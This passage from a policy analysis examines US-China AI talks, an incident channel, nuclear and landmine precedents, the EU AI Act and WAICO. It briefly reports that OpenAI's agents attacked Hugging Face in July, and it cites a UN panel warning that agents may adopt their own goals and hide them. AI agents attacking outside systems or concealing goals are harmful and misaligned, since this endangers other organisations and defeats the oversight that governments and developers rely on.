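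Fudan University (2026), whose centre on AI governance follows the talks, thought the Beijing meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* noted that the United States eased some controls on AI chips and that China suspended controls on rare earths until November. Neither of these trade concessions depended on safety. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the new Board of Trade also seemed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

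Trade officials nevertheless held the first AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of economic talks, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, wanted an emergency line for AI incidents and a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

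Xi's visit to Washington days later made the plan official. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are nearly identical, though the White House reported an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's English text still used "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

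The United States and the Soviet Union made a clearer commitment in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Without such a duty, a channel depends on each government's willingness to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

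Bessent raised expectations for the November round when he said on 10 November that the two sides would probably exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in any major military action that used AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That commitment is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. China's account was vaguer.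 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

| Subject | What the governments have announced | What remains open |
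|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both confirm it | Whether it will produce shared rules |
| Incident channel | Both have agreed to set it up | What counts as an incident, who answers, and what follows |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Whether the exchange took place |
| Military AI | Bessent reports agreement on human involvement | The exact wording, and any way to check it |
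| Limits on training or capability | Nothing | Everything |

The two governments do not appear to have published a joint testing standard from the November round. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so more could follow.

These steps have lasted because they require little of either country. Neither has given up chips, models or the ability to race, and either could abandon the talks tomorrow without being worse off. The United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right about a rule that keeps humans involved, but it would be harder to say the same of an agreement under which China would slow down. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but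 that their belief in AI's competitive value makes strong joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Nuclear inspectors mostly count material. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so it compares what enters and leaves each plant and investigates when some is missing. This method would not detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief or disloyal employee can copy the file and leave the original in place. The copy can then run anywhere with enough chips.

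Chips are more like plutonium, because factories make them in known numbers and the largest training runs need many thousands. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1945, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a limit that stopped a dangerous model today would, in three years, allow a model that would take eight times the limit to train now. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would reopen the argument about who was ahead.

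Countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost little income, because they could still sell nuclear electricity, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them help producing it. A country that stopped developing frontier AI would lose some of its most valuable products, so it would want far more in return than the treaty offered.

The biggest difference may be who owns the technology. The American government owned the bombs that Baruch offered to give up, but it does not own the models at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Without a new law, it could not reliably promise China that these companies would slow down. Beijing has more control over its companies, but it might reasonably ask why it should slow them down when Washington cannot do the same.

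Even the incident channel depends on companies. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was in the best position to know what they were doing. Bessent said that the company's management was responsible and that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI noticed and told the government. California requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, but nobody has explained how such a report would reach Beijing.

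## Rules made without the dominant power

Talks between the United States and China could take years to produce shared rules, if they ever do. Other governments don't have to wait, and some have already made AI rules or founded organisations of their own. Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether efforts like these can work without a dominant state supporting them.

### Why cooperation might not need a dominant state

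In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane made the classic case that international cooperation can continue after a dominant power declines. Many of his colleagues thought American dominance was ending and feared that the postwar trade and monetary systems would end with it. Keohane agreed that American power had helped create those systems, but he argued that other states found them useful and would have reasons to keep them after that power declined.

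A regime makes bargaining easier. Twenty governments that negotiate in pairs need 190 agreements, while in one forum they can work on a single text under procedures they already know. A regime also lets members see who is keeping the rules. Because the same governments meet year after year on many subjects, a state that cheats gets a bad reputation and finds it harder to make other deals.

Good monitoring can replace some of the pressure that a dominant state would apply. Suppose a state gains 3 a year while everyone complies. If it cheats, it gains 5 a year until the others notice, then 1 a year because cooperation has ended. Over ten years, complying is worth 30. Cheating is worth only 14 if the others notice after one year, but 38 if they take seven. In AI, monitoring would have to be very quick, since a developer that cheated for even one year might gain more than the current American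 lead.

Keohane thought states would find it easier to keep a regime than to create one, though a small group like the one in Snidal's model might also manage to create one. His main case study, the International Energy Agency, gave mixed evidence. Oil-importing countries set it up in 1974 under American leadership. In the 1979 oil shortage its members outbid one another and helped push up the price. They did better in 1980, when the agency encouraged them to use their stocks, but by then they also had more oil in storage.

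Joseph Grieco replied in 1988 that Keohane had left out a major obstacle. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if a rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use the difference against it. Grieco wrote this as a formula:

value of the deal = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. If V is 10 and W is 20, a state with k = 0.5 values the deal at 5 and accepts it, while a state with k = 1.5 values it at −5 and refuses.

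Canada has little reason to fear a British advantage in AI, but the United States and China have strong reasons to fear each other's. Snidal argued in 1991 that concern over relative gains hinders cooperation less as the number of states grows, since a state that falls behind one partner may gain on several others. Keohane's theory that states can cooperate without a dominant power therefore works best for the many countries that are not competing for first place, which are the countries that would be left if Washington stayed out.

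### The landmine ban and the International Criminal Court

In 1996 Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any one country could block a decision. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 of them signed a treaty with no exceptions. They could hardly have done so if they had needed the United States to sign.

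Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Over 50 countries once produced mines, but only about a dozen still do or keep the right to. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. But wars in Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere had pushed the number back above 6,000 by 2024.

The United States never joined the treaty, but for many years it came close to complying with it. It has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, and it has paid more than any other country to clear them. The treaty probably explains only part of this, since Congress had already banned exports in 1992. American policy has also changed with the president. Barack Obama banned the use of these mines outside Korea, Donald Trump lifted the ban in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed to send mines to Ukraine in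 2024.

Russia, another non-member, has done the treaty more harm. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia mined large parts of Ukraine, because they no longer wanted to be without a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using.

The United States has stayed out of the International Criminal Court and has also worked against it. Governments approved the court's founding treaty in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against. The court can try people from non-member countries for crimes on a member's territory, which was Washington's main objection. In 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries that would not promise to refuse to surrender Americans to the court, and in 2025 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor.

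Many members of the International Criminal Court rewrote their criminal law to cover genocide and war crimes. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments tended to kill fewer civilians after joining, although governments that meant to behave better may also have been more willing to join. The court convicted fewer than ten people of such crimes in its first two decades. It has no police, so it depends on governments to make arrests. The United States has helped when the suspects were other countries' citizens. It let the Security Council refer Darfur to the court in 2005 and voted to refer Libya in 2011.

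The landmine ban is the more encouraging precedent, but it is a poor guide for AI. Most landmines injure people in the country where they are buried, so Cambodia and Mozambique gained from clearing theirs regardless of what the United States did. If Cambodia banned frontier AI, Cambodians would be just as exposed to an accident in California.

### How European law reaches American developers

The EU's AI Act resembles the court more than the landmine ban, because it applies to outsiders. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has to follow the act no matter where it trained the model. It must document the model and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious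 incidents.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Unlike the criminal court, the Commission doesn't need anyone to make an arrest, because it controls access to a market the companies want.

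*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra requests for developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of late November, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or removed a model.

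The EU has delayed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. The delay matters less for severe risks, because the EU did not delay the duties for the most capable models.

Staffing is a more serious weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter in November, several European organisations and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build up the means to check claims about computing power and test results.

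The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap in the EU's AI Act. The act covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission is poorly placed to catch a failure inside an American laboratory before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai.

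### Whether companies apply European rules everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the *Brussels effect*. She expects it when the EU has a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules, when the people the rules protect cannot easily move elsewhere, and when companies would find it costly to treat markets differently. Apple, for example, put USB-C ports on its new iPhones worldwide from 2023 after the EU required them. But terms of service are easier to vary between markets than manufacturing is. In 2018, shortly before a strict European privacy law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones.

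AI developers can also treat markets differently when a rule delays release. Suppose a company earns 100 a year, 20 of it in Europe. A month's delay would cost it about 8.3 if it applied everywhere, but about 1.7 if it applied only in Europe. If the EU required a month of checks before release, the company would probably launch in the United States first. Testing is harder to limit to one market, so European rules are more likely to spread if they require testing and security than if they delay release.

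A company can also leave a market. In 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU.

There is little evidence so far of a Brussels effect, in which the act would make companies take precautions outside Europe that they wouldn't have taken anyway. The leading American developers generally have one safety policy for the whole world, but Anthropic and OpenAI published such policies in 2023, before the EU had finished the act, and in 2024 more than a dozen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. The European code largely turned those promises into duties, which is still useful because a company that drops its policy now risks a fine.

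Other governments may also copy EU law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets extra duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. But the EU's own delays and American tariff threats make copying less attractive.

### International bodies with little or no American support

There is no shortage of forums. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments have added AI to the work of existing organisations and created new ones, but that their commitments are mostly non-binding and only a few states take part continuously. Four efforts matter most here:

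| Body | Members | What it can do | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Publish assessments | Voted against appointing its members |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members, with companies and researchers | Hold discussions | Opposes UN control of AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding countries, led by China | Coordinate policy, standards and training | Outside |
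| International network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Run joint tests and compare methods | Founding member and first chair |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been the most useful of the UN's efforts so far. In September it published an assessment of the attack on Hugging Face, which found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) adds the graver concern that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. Governments without an AI laboratory can use such assessments when deciding what to buy or regulate.

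But the panel cannot make a company hand over evidence, and neither it nor the dialogue can write binding law. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need advice that takes account of politics, while scientists need to be free of political influence. He warns that the panel could lose its authority if it fails to meet either need.

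China proposed WAICO in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the following July. By November it had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited by Yicai. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but no Western or strongly Western-aligned country, according to India's World, a foreign policy magazine. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. It takes effect after three ratifications, and China's was the first.

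WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its council will try to decide by consensus and otherwise by two-thirds of the members who vote (Magliveras, 2026). If all 38 founders ratified and 26 attended and voted, 18 votes would pass a decision, so China could be outvoted. But China supplies the headquarters and much of the technology, so few members will want to oppose it.

Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 expects it to normalize Chinese ideas about state control of information by training officials and setting standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it mostly combines projects China already runs with individual countries, and that Chinese norms will spread more through Chinese models than through documents. Her view fits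 the evidence better so far, since China has announced training courses and a weather-warning system but no safety standard. She adds that WAICO could make AI safer if it got Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously. WAICO is better placed to ask them to do this than any American-led group.

The network of safety institutes has no power over developers, but it does technical work that the others don't. In 2025 several of its members tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English. An institute working only in English would probably have missed this. The United States chaired the network when it began in 2024. Britain took over as coordinator in late 2025, and the members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The network has continued with less American leadership, much as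 Keohane would have expected, though the United States is still represented in it and China has never been a member.

### Middle powers as brokers

Some medium-sized countries have good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and could help the two governments deal with each other. Tran (2026) develops this idea in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, using South Korea, Singapore and India as examples, which she calls "technological swing states".

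Tran starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and records of how a company works, which gives influence to whoever runs the audits. The United States and China cannot easily check each other's claims. A country that both trust could certify systems for them, or translate one side's rules into terms the other accepts. Tran calls this *normative intermediation*. Swing states can also delay choosing a side, or align with each power on different subjects.

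Singapore has already done some of this. In 2023 it published a comparison of its own AI testing framework with the American government's, so that companies could meet both without duplicating work. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research.

These tasks did not require access to secrets, but a broker that certified frontier models would have to see information that developers keep from their rivals. The US government might fear that anything Singapore learned would reach China. Swing states also have a reason to stay vague because they benefit from good relations with both sides, while a certifier sometimes has to say that one side has failed. These states therefore seem more useful as hosts and translators than as inspectors.

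### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues want medium-sized countries to build their own AI models instead of depending on others'. They project that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, and the computing cluster behind it about $20.6 billion. Each country would struggle to pay that alone. Training costs the same however many countries later use the model, so it makes sense to share the cost, as European governments did for Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN.

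The group would start with some computing power and talent. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the group, because it includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return.

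Compute is the bigger obstacle. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to its new computing sites, roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028, and it would have to spread that money across several countries and many users. The blueprint concedes that members would need to invest much more to keep up. It recommends concentrating on reliable models, which banks and hospitals might prefer to slightly more capable ones. Most of the chips would still come from Nvidia, so Washington could refuse to license their export, except perhaps to members that make something the US cannot do without.

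A joint laboratory would let researchers outside the United States and China study the inner workings of an advanced model without asking a company's permission. But it would also add a competitor, which usually makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the laboratory stayed a year behind the leading models and published its safety work, the benefits would probably outweigh the harm, but its members would be paying billions for a model that was not the best.

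### What other governments can and cannot do alone

Governments can develop tests, pay for safety research and publish assessments without American help. They can also examine open-weight models as closely as they like. Since the best of these are only months behind the frontier, a British or Japanese institute can learn a lot about dangerous abilities without access to anything secret. It can then warn hospitals and banks and help them fix their software.

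Rules for models on the market can also be made without the dominant power, if the market is large. The EU can demand test results and incident reports from American companies as long as they would rather comply than leave. Switzerland or Kenya could not do this alone, but either could copy the European requirements, and complying there too would cost developers little extra. Even the EU has to accept much of what companies tell it without checking until it has more than a few dozen evaluators.

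Other governments have no reliable way to inspect a model that an American company uses only internally, or to make American companies slow down. If every country except the United States agreed to limit training runs, the most capable developers would carry on as before. WAICO might one day influence Chinese developers, but China probably wouldn't accept a limit that didn't also apply to American developers.

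The Netherlands and Taiwan are partial exceptions. American companies cannot expand their computing for long without ASML's chipmaking machines and TSMC's factories, so the two governments could in theory make supply conditional on the United States regulating its AI labs. But both rely on American protection, and Taiwan could hardly risk losing it over a limit on AI training.

European leaders seem to accept that they need Washington for the rest. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, hoping that President Trump's weaker position would make agreement easier. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Governments could meanwhile agree on what counts as a serious incident and what companies should report. A future American government could then adopt definitions that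 American companies were already using in Europe.
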